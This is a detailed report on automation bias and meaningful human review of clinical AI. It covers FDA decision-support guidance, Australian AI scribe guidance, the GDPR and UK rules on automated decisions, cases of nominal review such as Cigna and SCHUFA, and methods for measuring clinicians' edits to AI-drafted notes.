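FDA's 2022 version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* used automation bias differently, as part of its case for regulating software that gave one specific answer, including any software that produced a risk score for a disease. It defined the term under the third criterion, on supporting clinicians. It argued that users are more likely to accept a single answer as correct than to weigh it against other information, whereas a list of options or complete information would give them more to consider.

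In 2026, FDA moved the definition of automation bias to the fourth criterion, on independent review, and dropped the argument about single answers. It still considers the "level of software automation" but no longer explains how that level affects the bias.

The move changes little for urgent uses, since the 2022 version already excluded them under both criteria, but it did cause some confusion. The National Law Review noted that the 6 January text still excluded time-critical software under the third criterion in at least one place, and suggested this was an oversight. It apparently was, because FDA deleted the leftover wording in the 29 January version and described the change as a minor correction.

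The change is larger for software that gives a single recommendation. Automation bias used to be a reason to regulate such software even when the clinician had plenty of time. Now it is a reason mainly when she has too little time to check the answer, so more depends on her review than before.

FDA did not cite new evidence that single answers are less risky than it had thought. Covington reports that critics said the old conditions went beyond the statute and seemed to require developers to list several options even where only one made clinical sense. The second objection seems right to me, because padding a list with treatments nobody should choose is unlikely to make a clinician more careful, but that doesn't mean she will check a single plausible answer.

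Cooley objects that FDA still supports its concern with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common. This criticism of the footnote is fair, though there is much more evidence for automation bias than that article. FDA's unqualified statement that urgency increases the bias has weaker support, since the experiments cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* had mixed results on time pressure. But the exclusion of urgent uses doesn't depend on that claim, because a clinician who has no time to read the basis for a recommendation cannot review it, whether or not she is biased.

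### Two pairs of examples

FDA illustrates its enforcement discretion with products that it would leave alone, each followed by a changed version that it would regulate.

One product resembles the hospital's drafting system. It takes a radiologist's written findings about an image and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. FDA says the output should be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a health professional. The software fails the third criterion because it gives a single recommendation, but FDA would not enforce device requirements against it.

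If the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, FDA would regulate it under the first criterion, even if a radiologist reviewed, revised and finalised the draft just as carefully. FDA would also regulate a version that bases its diagnosis on information nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies. Review by a clinician is therefore necessary for the lighter treatment but not sufficient.

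The phrase "reviewed, revised, and finalized" probably means that the professional should revise a draft where necessary, not edit every draft, since some need no changes. FDA doesn't recommend recording the revisions or suggest how many to expect.

In the other pair, the software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would use its discretion not to regulate it if a single risk estimate is clinically appropriate. In 2022, that discretion was not available, and the same software would have failed the third criterion because it produced a risk score. If the software instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion and FDA would regulate it. The two predictions can use the same inputs and go to the same doctor, and differ only in how much time she has to think about the result.

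The slides for the March town hall, by Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, name the criterion that each changed version fails. Several other pairs turn on the same two issues, the type of input and the time available:

| FDA would leave this alone | FDA would regulate this | Criterion failed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
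| Drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | Also analyses PET scans | 1 |
| Assigns patients with chronic low back pain to one care pathway | Recommends pathways for acute back pain that may need immediate treatment | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital, to guide immediate escalation of care | 4 |

The treatment plan for cognitive impairment is probably the closest match for the hospital's new version. It suggests that FDA might leave that version alone too, at least for conditions that aren't urgent and have one appropriate plan.

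### What follows for monitoring after release

The fourth criterion concerns whether the developer intends to enable independent review and whether the product's design and labelling support that intention, not what clinicians do once the hospital switches the software on. If clinicians accepted every recommendation for a year without opening a single source, that alone would not make the software a device. A developer that advertised its product as making review unnecessary would be more likely to fail the criterion, because the advertisement would be evidence of its intent.

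Device requirements do not apply to Non-Device CDS, and FDA does not intend to enforce them against products under its enforcement discretion. The guidance does not recommend that developers or hospitals track how often clinicians change or reject recommendations. Both kinds of product go without device oversight partly because clinicians can check their recommendations, but FDA does not ask for evidence that clinicians do so.

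Under the Cures Act, the government can order a type of software returned to device law if it finds that the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first give notice and allow time for comments. If someone collected evidence that clinicians regularly approved dangerous recommendations, that evidence might support such an order.

For AI products that are devices, FDA has shown more interest in what happens after release. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in the real world. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that FDA asked about ways to detect, assess and mitigate changes in performance over time, and suggested that ongoing, systematic monitoring was increasingly relevant. FDA said the request built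 on a November 2024 advisory committee meeting.

FDA's request for public comment on AI-enabled medical devices covered user behaviour. *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists "human-AI interaction and user experience" among the topics, alongside performance metrics, data sources, and the triggers for responding to a problem. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, FDA also asked about using human expert review to evaluate devices after deployment. These topics matter because a device can stay just as accurate while its users become less careful, and monitoring that only checks the software's output against the right answer would miss the change.

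However, a request for comment creates no duties, and this one concerned medical devices. It did not cover software that qualifies as Non-Device CDS, for which the clinician's review is a more important safeguard.

### AI scribes

The hospital's original system drafts notes without proposing treatment, and such tools are often called AI scribes. In the United States, it may not need the exception for decision support, because the Cures Act has a separate exception for administrative support. Covington notes that FDA has previously signalled that some clinical documentation software falls under that exception. Such software would not have to meet the four criteria for decision support, including the one on independent review. Covington adds that FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear.

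Australian guidance addresses the reviewer more directly. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) warns clinicians about automation bias by name. Its companion document on AI scribes, *AI Safety Scenario* (2025), applies the warning to clinicians who accept a scribe's notes as accurate and complete.

Under both documents, clinicians should review every output promptly, ideally during the consultation or as it ends, and correct any errors before saving the note. The hospital's clinician would therefore check each note while she still remembers the conversation. She should look for invented content, missing information, excessive summarising and bias related to the patient's characteristics. A scribe might make up a diagnosis, leave a step out of a treatment plan, or confuse "medication" with "mediation". She remains responsible for the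 accuracy and completeness of the record.

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medical devices, generally does not treat scribes as devices if they only assist with administrative work. But according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a scribe that adds recommended tests or treatments to a summary is a device. In its scenario, the Commission is slightly more cautious, saying that suggesting a diagnosis or treatment not mentioned to the patient "may trigger" the requirement to register, even if the software was not originally intended to do so.

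The hospital's new version would therefore probably be a regulated device in Australia, while the FDA might not regulate much of it. The Commission also warns that a software update can add such a function without anyone telling the clinician. A hospital that buys an unregulated scribe could then end up using an unregistered device.

When a scribe is not regulated as a medical device, the safeguards depend largely on the people using it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA warning around digital scribe safety* quotes Australia's health department as warning that quality assurance "relies on clinicians reviewing scribe outputs for accuracy" before they upload the notes. AGPAL, which accredits Australian general practices, reminds them that their duties on privacy, consumer law, cybersecurity and professional conduct still apply. At state level, Safer Care Victoria's (2025) guidance for public health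 services covers every clinical profession that uses scribes to write medical records, but not the use of scribes to minute staff meetings.

The Commission expects clinicians to monitor the scribe by noting what it does well and badly, discussing this at meetings where colleagues review the tool's performance, and reporting harm and near misses. It also expects them to tell their organisation and the developer if the quality of the notes declines. The Commission does not ask for an edit rate, a comparison of drafts with signed notes, or a test of whether reviewers catch errors.

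This kind of monitoring only captures errors that somebody notices. If a clinician signs a note without noticing that it still lists the blood thinner, she won't raise the error at the meeting, and the scribe will appear more accurate than it is. The more clinicians over-rely on the scribe, the fewer problems they will report. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that the software has improved or that clinicians have stopped reading its notes.

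Comparing drafts with signed notes would at least give the hospital a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to report, but the hospital has to keep the drafts to do this. The Commission tells clinicians to save the authorised version and label it as made with AI, but it also tells them to take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information they no longer need. A hospital that wants to study its clinicians' edits should therefore decide, before the software deletes the drafts and recordings, how long it needs them and on what legal basis it can keep them.

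## When human involvement does not count: data protection law and documented cases

If a system makes a serious decision about someone and nobody really checks it, data protection law gives that person rights against the organisation, which may also be breaking the law. This applies even if an employee approves whatever the system produces. Nominal oversight can therefore be a legal problem for a hospital even where the AI Act and medical device law do not apply.

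### Article 22 and the token human step

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or reliability.

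An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. It can use health data in such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

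Guidelines from EU data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The European Data Protection Board endorsed them in May 2018, as the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* notes. Under the guidelines, if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change a decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

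Drafting an outpatient note is probably not a decision about the patient under Article 22, although a wrong note can lead to a bad decision. But if the hospital also used a system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a nurse approved each ranking without looking at it, Article 22 would probably apply. The hospital would then need explicit consent or a suitable law to use a system it had regarded as decision support, and a patient with chest pain is poorly placed to give consent.

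### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase data the applicant thought was wrong. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

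The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans when the score was too low.

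The Court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain them.

After this judgment, how closely people follow a system's output can affect which legal rules apply to that output. But the Court didn't set a percentage, and it ruled on whether the score counted as a decision, not on how carefully bank employees reviewed applications. An employee could read every file carefully and still refuse nearly everyone with a poor score, because many of those applicants have unpaid debts.

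SCHUFA calculates scores for its own business, but the hospital's software supplier would usually process patient data on the hospital's instructions. Unlike the bank, the hospital would therefore probably be responsible for the whole automated decision, and could not point to the supplier as the one that made it.

### Compliance with the AI Act is not enough

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a deployer can meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. This is possible because the Act's duties mostly concern the design of the system and the people the deployer assigns to oversee it, while Article 22 depends on how a particular decision was made. They warn that automation bias matters most where the law assumes a human decision but a machine in fact directs it.

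A hospital could buy a compliant triage system, train its nurses well and give them full authority to change the ranking, and a nurse might still accept forty rankings in ten minutes on a crowded night. The hospital could produce the training records and written policy, but it would struggle to show that a person, rather than the software, made those forty decisions. A good average over the year wouldn't help those patients either, since Article 22 gives its right to each person.

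Conversely, a hospital could breach the AI Act without making any solely automated decisions. This would happen if a nurse assessed every patient thoroughly but the hospital did not keep the logs the Act requires.

### A presumption of automation

In its September 2025 paper, the EDPS goes further and recommends "a presumption of automation by default" wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The deployer should then treat the system as if it operated autonomously and provide effective oversight, for example through an interface that makes the operator think critically.

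The reasoning is that an operator who accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it adds nothing to the decision, so the process is in effect automated. The EDPS cites the researcher Ben Wagner's term for this, "quasi-automation". Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives no figure for this and doesn't report what the officers looked at before they agreed.

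This presumption is not law. The EDPS says that its paper offers no legal interpretation and that it is not claiming recommendation systems are automated decision-making systems. It also supervises the EU's own institutions, not hospitals. The presumption still makes sense as a working rule for managers, because it leaves the organisation to show that its reviewers check the output, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that they don't. It would work less well as a legal rule, because the EDPS doesn't define "heavily" and people who use a very accurate system should agree with it most of the time.

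### The UK test since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* says the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, are not retroactive, and move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

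The new text also defines a decision as solely automated if the organisation reaches it without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK regulator, explained how it interprets this definition in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires human involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

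An organisation can document most of this list in advance with job descriptions and training records. But whether the reviewer actually considered the data depends on what she did in each case, and this is the item most exposed to automation bias.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Typing in the data doesn't count either, nor does designing the system, which happens before it makes any decision about a real person. The involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision. For example, a senior nurse who reviews a tenth of the triage rankings the morning after they are used hasn't taken part in any of the decisions.

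Sampling can still be useful. In another chapter, *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), the ICO suggests manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions for bias or discriminatory effects. It treats this as quality control, separate from human involvement in a particular patient's case.

Organisations must also consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The ICO says profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the outcome. For example, a nurse can check whether a system recorded a patient's age correctly much more easily than she can check a risk score that combines thirty facts about the patient in a way she can't see.

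### How the test applies to the hospital

If the hospital were in the UK, its note-drafting system would probably fall outside these rules, for the same reason as under EU law. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the closest example in the draft guidance, saying that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is unlikely to have a legal or similarly significant effect in most cases. That example only partly supports the hospital's position, because a clinical note can have more serious consequences than meeting minutes.

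The ICO describes a clearer case, in which a hospital's system sorts incoming patients into urgency categories by symptoms, medical history and demographic indicators. Predicting a patient's risk is profiling, and using that prediction to triage patients without meaningful human involvement is automated decision-making.

The new law makes it easier for many organisations to automate significant decisions legally, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a decision based even partly on health data still needs either the patient's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest condition. A UK hospital whose nurses approve rankings without reading them could therefore break the law, much as an EU hospital would.

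The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while an organisation is making a decision, from human intervention, a safeguard that a person can request after a solely automated decision. The intervention must also be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs access to the original facts and must consider any new evidence the person provides.

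A reviewer probably has a better chance of finding an error at this later stage, because the patient may tell her what is wrong. But the organisation has up to a month to respond, or three months if the request is complex, and a patient whom an automated triage system has placed too low in the queue needs a reviewer to notice within minutes.

### What the UK regulator asks organisations to record

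In the draft guidance, the ICO tells organisations that they "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision", but it doesn't specify what the record should contain. A box marked "reviewed" would be a record, but a poor one, because a nurse can tick it without looking at the patient's details. A more useful record would show which information the nurse opened, when she opened it and why she accepted or changed the ranking.

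In its chapters on the definition and the safeguards, the ICO does not ask for an override rate. Its closest advice is to monitor how often reviewers change decisions that people have challenged. It says that frequent changes may indicate a problem with the system, but does not say what it might mean if reviewers hardly ever changed a decision.

These chapters also don't mention automation bias, even in the list of risks. The ICO does name it in *Human review*, a separate guide for technical and compliance staff that still refers to the old Article 22. The guide attributes human review that isn't meaningful to automation bias and systems that are hard to interpret. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads and enough time, and to log when and why reviewers override AI decisions.

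An organisation with such a log can calculate its override rate if it also counts the decisions that reviewers accepted. The ICO doesn't ask for this rate or set a target for it. It suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, but doesn't expect it. In this exercise, the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful, which would test the reviewer's attention far more directly than the log.

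The ICO was once more explicit about the legal consequences of routinely agreeing with a system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice that regular monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system's outputs and cannot show they have genuinely assessed them. These reviewers' decisions may then count as solely automated.

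If a nurse accepts 99% of the system's rankings, her manager has reason to ask how she works. If she can point to the observations she checked, the high rate may simply mean that the system is good. If she can't, the hospital has a problem, even if she accepts only 90%.

All of the 2026 guidance is still a draft. The ICO consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and the ICO's undated *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guidance will also inform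 a statutory code of practice, so the wording on records could still become more specific.

### Hiring managers and low scores

The UK regulator, the ICO, has applied its test to recruitment. *Recruitment rewired* draws on evidence the ICO gathered between March 2025 and January 2026 from more than 30 employers that had volunteered to talk to it. Many used tools that analyse applicants' written answers or skills tests and score their fit for the job.

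Most employers told the regulator that these tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same ICO report, says managers were often unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

The regulator's case study describes a manager who sees each applicant's answers along with a red, amber or green score. Her training taught her to review every applicant. In practice she starts with the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, so they are solely automated decisions even though she clicked the button herself.

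The manager may well be using her time sensibly. If she has one post to fill and thirty good applicants, reading the lowest-scoring hundred will seldom change whom she hires. But a wrong score can be corrected only if somebody reads that applicant's answers, and the manager reads the answers of the people who need it least. An override rate for the whole process could hide this, because it would combine her careful choices among the green applicants with the red group, where she makes no choices at all.

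The ICO gives employers two lawful options. They can meaningfully involve a person in the decision about every applicant, or they can accept that some decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The second option gives an employer with 5,000 applications and two managers an alternative to falsely claiming that somebody reads them all.

The regulator didn't publish an override rate or review times, and its report was based on voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation. The report is good evidence that nominal review occurs in recruitment, but it can't show how common the practice is. Employers who were willing to talk to a regulator may also differ from those who weren't.

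The report casts doubt on what organisations say about their own checking, because most of the recruiters would presumably have said that they checked the AI's outputs. The ICO's draft impact assessment for the new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs. Two thirds reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight.

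### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

In Poland, researchers did have an override rate. From 2014, job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on information such as age, disability, time out of work and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get. People in the third group, rated furthest from finding work, were eligible for little. Officially, the profile was only advice, and a clerk could change it.

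The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, highlighted figures showing that clerks changed the profile in only about 0.6% of cases. Explanations included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

Those explanations make the 0.6% override rate more informative. An excellent profiling system could produce a rate that low, but clerks who feared their supervisors would also have left a bad system's profiles unchanged. Even with the explanations, the number of errors among the other 99.4% is unknown, because nobody independently judged which profile each person should have received.

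The Polish government abandoned the system in 2019, after the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in June 2018. The Tribunal did so because ministers had set out which personal data the system used in a regulation, when the constitution required a statute. The override rate was useful to critics, but it was not the reason the system ended, and the Tribunal could decide the case without considering whether the clerks' review was real.

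### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In the best-known case of apparently nominal review, the evidence is how long reviewers spent on claims rather than how often they overrode the system. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected certain claims. A computer system flagged tests and procedures that Cigna would not pay for given the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off the denials in batches.

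Internal records showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work in total, while spending one minute on each would have taken about 5,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple code matching, not AI, and sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. These points bear on how much harm the process caused, but they don't explain how a doctor could assess a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. Cigna's defence was partly that such claims didn't need that kind of assessment.

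The average of 1.2 seconds per claim is stronger evidence that review was nominal than Poland's override rate. A reviewer who agrees with the computer 99.4% of the time may have read everything, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A five-minute average would not have proved that the doctors studied each file, since they could have left claims open while doing something else. An average can also hide the fact that somebody opened a few claims and nobody opened thousands of others.

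The report led a committee of the US House of Representatives to ask Cigna about the process, and patients sued in federal court in California. They argued that their insurance plans and state law entitled them to a proper review by a doctor. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage of a case, an American court generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had reviewed the insurance claims or whether the reported average was accurate.

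## How to measure edits to AI drafts

None of the laws or guidance described so far defines an edit, so a hospital measuring how often its clinicians change drafts has to choose its own definition. That choice can affect the edit rate as much as the clinicians' behaviour does.

To measure edits, the hospital stores each draft and the approved version, aligns the two texts, chooses a unit to count, counts the changes, and classifies them by meaning and severity. Classification is needed because a count alone can barely distinguish a corrected dose from a moved comma. A short program can do most of this work, but classification takes judgement.

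### From two texts to a list of edits

The hospital needs the draft exactly as the clinician first saw it and the note exactly as she signed it. If the software overwrites the draft while she types, the hospital can't compare the two. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 pairs of note sections from the University of California, Irvine, where audit trails in the health record kept both texts. Storing the software version with each pair also helps, because an update can suddenly change the figures.

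Next, a program aligns the two texts and marks the differences. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the Myers algorithm in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* This standard method finds the shortest series of insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. It works well for changed words but poorly for moved paragraphs. If the clinician moves the medicine list to the top of the note without altering it, the program will usually mark the list as deleted in one place and inserted in another.

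Edits can be counted by document, section, sentence or field. Counting by document is easiest, but a note with one added comma then counts the same as a note the clinician rewrote. Counting by section at least shows whether the clinician changed the patient's history or the treatment plan.

Comparing sentences gives more detail, but the hospital needs a rule for when a reworded sentence is still the same sentence. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, gave each pair of sentences a similarity score. They treated a score of 97 or more as unchanged, a score from 75 up to 97 as a replacement, and a lower score as one sentence deleted and another inserted.

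The upper threshold would be risky in safety monitoring. If a clinician changes "Continue lisinopril 40 mg once daily." to 10 mg, the two sentences are still 97.3% alike on a common character-matching score, so a program with this threshold would record no edit. That matters little in a study of words such as "likely", but a hospital that used the same threshold could miss the corrections it most wants to see.

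Comparing fields avoids this problem because it records doses of 10 and 40 as a mismatch. But the hospital first needs software that can extract each medicine, dose and frequency from the text, and the comparison will miss anything the hospital didn't define as a field.

### The main measures

The simplest measure is the share of drafts that clinicians approve unchanged. The rest make up the share with any edit. The share with a content edit counts only drafts where the clinician changed what the next reader would learn from the note about the patient or the care. The last two are both versions of the edit rate, E, so E is hard to interpret unless a report states which kind of edit it counts.

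Normalised edit distance measures how much of the text changed:

(insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ length

The hospital can measure edit distance in words or characters and divide it by the length of the draft or of the signed note. Dividing by the signed note's length can give a result above 100%. If a clinician deletes 15 words from a 25-word draft, the distance is 60% of the draft's length but 150% of the signed note's. Dividing by the longer of the two texts keeps the result between 0 and 100%.

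Programs also differ on substitutions. Some record a changed word as one deletion plus one insertion, which doubles its score.

### Classifying by meaning and severity

A single decision can change a note in several places. If a clinician corrects a diagnosis and then deletes the matching treatment two paragraphs later, a text-comparison program will report two changes. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, would count them as one "atomic edit", defined as the smallest change attributable to "a single underlying clinician intent". They used a language model to extract these edits from 30,000 patient encounters. Using a model makes extraction feasible at that scale, but the model has to infer the clinician's intent from the text.

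People also find it hard to classify edits. Guo and colleagues sorted edits under 11 codes, including medication, symptoms, abbreviations and politeness. Their eight coders had an agreement score of 0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers then settled disagreements by discussion, but a hospital with 10,000 notes a month could do this only for a sample.

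Schemes also differ on which edits count as changes to content. If a clinician changes "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes", Guo and colleagues' codebook classifies the edit as language and style, while Jeong and colleagues treat a change in confidence as clinical. The clinical label seems better for a safety measure, since the word "likely" may lead the next doctor to order a test.

To measure the severity of edits, the hospital could borrow a scale from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026). Physicians in that study rated each error in a draft from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it). An irrelevant detail about a patient's ability to use a computer scored 1, and an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain scored 4. Applied to edits, the scale measures the harm an error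 could have caused if the clinician had not changed it.

### One short note, four ways

Suppose the hospital's system drafts this note, which is 25 words long:

> Blood pressure is well controlled at home. He has had no dizziness or falls. Continue lisinopril 40 mg once daily. Recheck kidney function in March.

Lisinopril lowers blood pressure. The patient takes 10 mg and the clinician told him to stay on that dose, so the draft's 40 mg is four times too high and could make him faint.

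Suppose four clinicians each receive this draft for the same patient. One signs it unchanged. Another changes 40 to 10. A third, who likes shorthand, replaces the first two sentences with "Home BP readings at goal. Denies dizziness or falls." The fourth adds "Nurse gave flu vaccine today." to the end.

| Change before signing | Any edit | Content edit | Words changed | Distance ÷ draft length | Distance ÷ signed length |
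|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Corrects the dose | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Rewords two sentences | Yes | No | 10 | 40% | 50% |
| Adds the vaccine | Yes | Yes | 5 | 20% | 17% |

The clinician's rewording kept four of the original 14 words, replaced five and deleted five, so the distance is 10. Her harmless rewording scores ten times as high as the dose correction. If the hospital counted characters instead of words, the dose correction would count as one change in 148, or less than 1%.

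Clinicians approved one of the four notes unchanged (25%) and edited the other three (75%), changing the content of two of those three (50% of all notes). The average edit distance was 16% of the draft's length. Three of the four signed notes still have the wrong dose.

Corrections of real errors can be just as short. In *AI and the Clinical Note*, Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting that changes one word, a distance of 0.2% in a 500-word note. A monitor who sorted notes by distance and inspected only the highest scores would probably miss that correction.

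### Choices that move the figure

Template text can change the measured edit rate even when people review drafts in the same way. If the system adds 75 words of standard advice to every draft, a 25-word note becomes 100 words long, and a one-word dose correction falls from 4% of the text to 1%. If the health record adds the same advice at signing instead, every note counts as edited, including those nobody changed. The hospital should remove template text before it compares drafts with signed notes.

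Clinicians also add things the draft could not have contained, such as a test result that arrived after the visit. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covers 248 notes in which clinicians added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Additions and deletions together equal about 46% of the AI's 44,589 words, and deletions alone about 5%. A hospital could report either figure as the amount of editing.

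Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes in their 30,000 encounters contained at least one piece of clinical content that the model's inputs did not support. The clinician may have learned it by examining the patient in silence or speaking to a colleague after the recording ended. The researchers have ties to Abridge, which sells AI scribes and has some interest in finding that edits reflect missing information more than mistakes. But the emergency department's figures also suggest that added text makes up much of the editing.

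Some corrections happen before a draft exists. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), some clinicians described saying findings aloud, such as which arm had a rash, so that the software would record them. Others summarised the plan at the end of the visit. This may improve the draft and lower the edit rate, but it only moves the effort into the consultation.

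Several of those clinicians also wanted to be able to tell the software to rewrite a draft. If the hospital allowed this and stored only the last version, a clinician who had the software fix the dose would appear to have signed without changing anything. The hospital should therefore keep every draft.

A clinician may also notice a wrong dose the morning after signing a note and correct it then. A log that ends at the signature would record the draft as approved without changes. The error may have spread before the correction, since the next medication list may repeat a wrong dose, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*. The log should count corrections made after signing separately and record how long after signing each one was made.

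The data a study excludes can matter as much as how it defines an edit. Zhou and colleagues began with 98,311 pairs of sections and dropped more than a third because the clinician's text was empty or the clinician's specialty was missing. An empty section may mean the clinician rejected everything the AI wrote, so excluding it could remove some of the heaviest edits from the data.

### What clinicians changed in practice

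Taylor's pilot at the University of California, Davis, is unusual in reporting both errors and edits. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The organisers asked each physician to assess 10 drafts on each of two days. Most assessed fewer, and together they assessed 356, or 4.7% of the notes. The sample was not random, and it depended on who kept answering the survey.

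The physicians judged drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real information that the AI wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error the physician rated 4 or 5. This is the pilot's draft error rate, p, for serious errors. At the hypothetical hospital, the same rate would mean about 530 such drafts a month.

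A physician who saw the patient knows things that no outside expert could learn from the text. But nobody checked the ratings against the recordings, so the true error rates may be higher.

The edit figures came from the scribe's vendor, which divided word-level edits by the length of the final note. Because of technical problems, it could supply them for only 960 individual notes. Physicians signed 143 of those, or 14.9%, without any edits, and the median note had 9.0% of its words changed. Taylor reports the errors and the edits separately, so the results don't show whether the physicians corrected the 19 serious errors.

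The average share of words that individual physicians changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat), yet all 26 otolaryngology drafts that physicians assessed received a perfect quality score. Only three otolaryngologists took part, and the edit data cover just 21 of their notes, but the contrast suggests that heavy editing can reflect how a doctor likes to write.

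*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports a similar pattern in another medical group. Clinicians there estimated that 21.1% of 494 notes needed no edits and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. These figures did not come from comparing stored versions of the notes.

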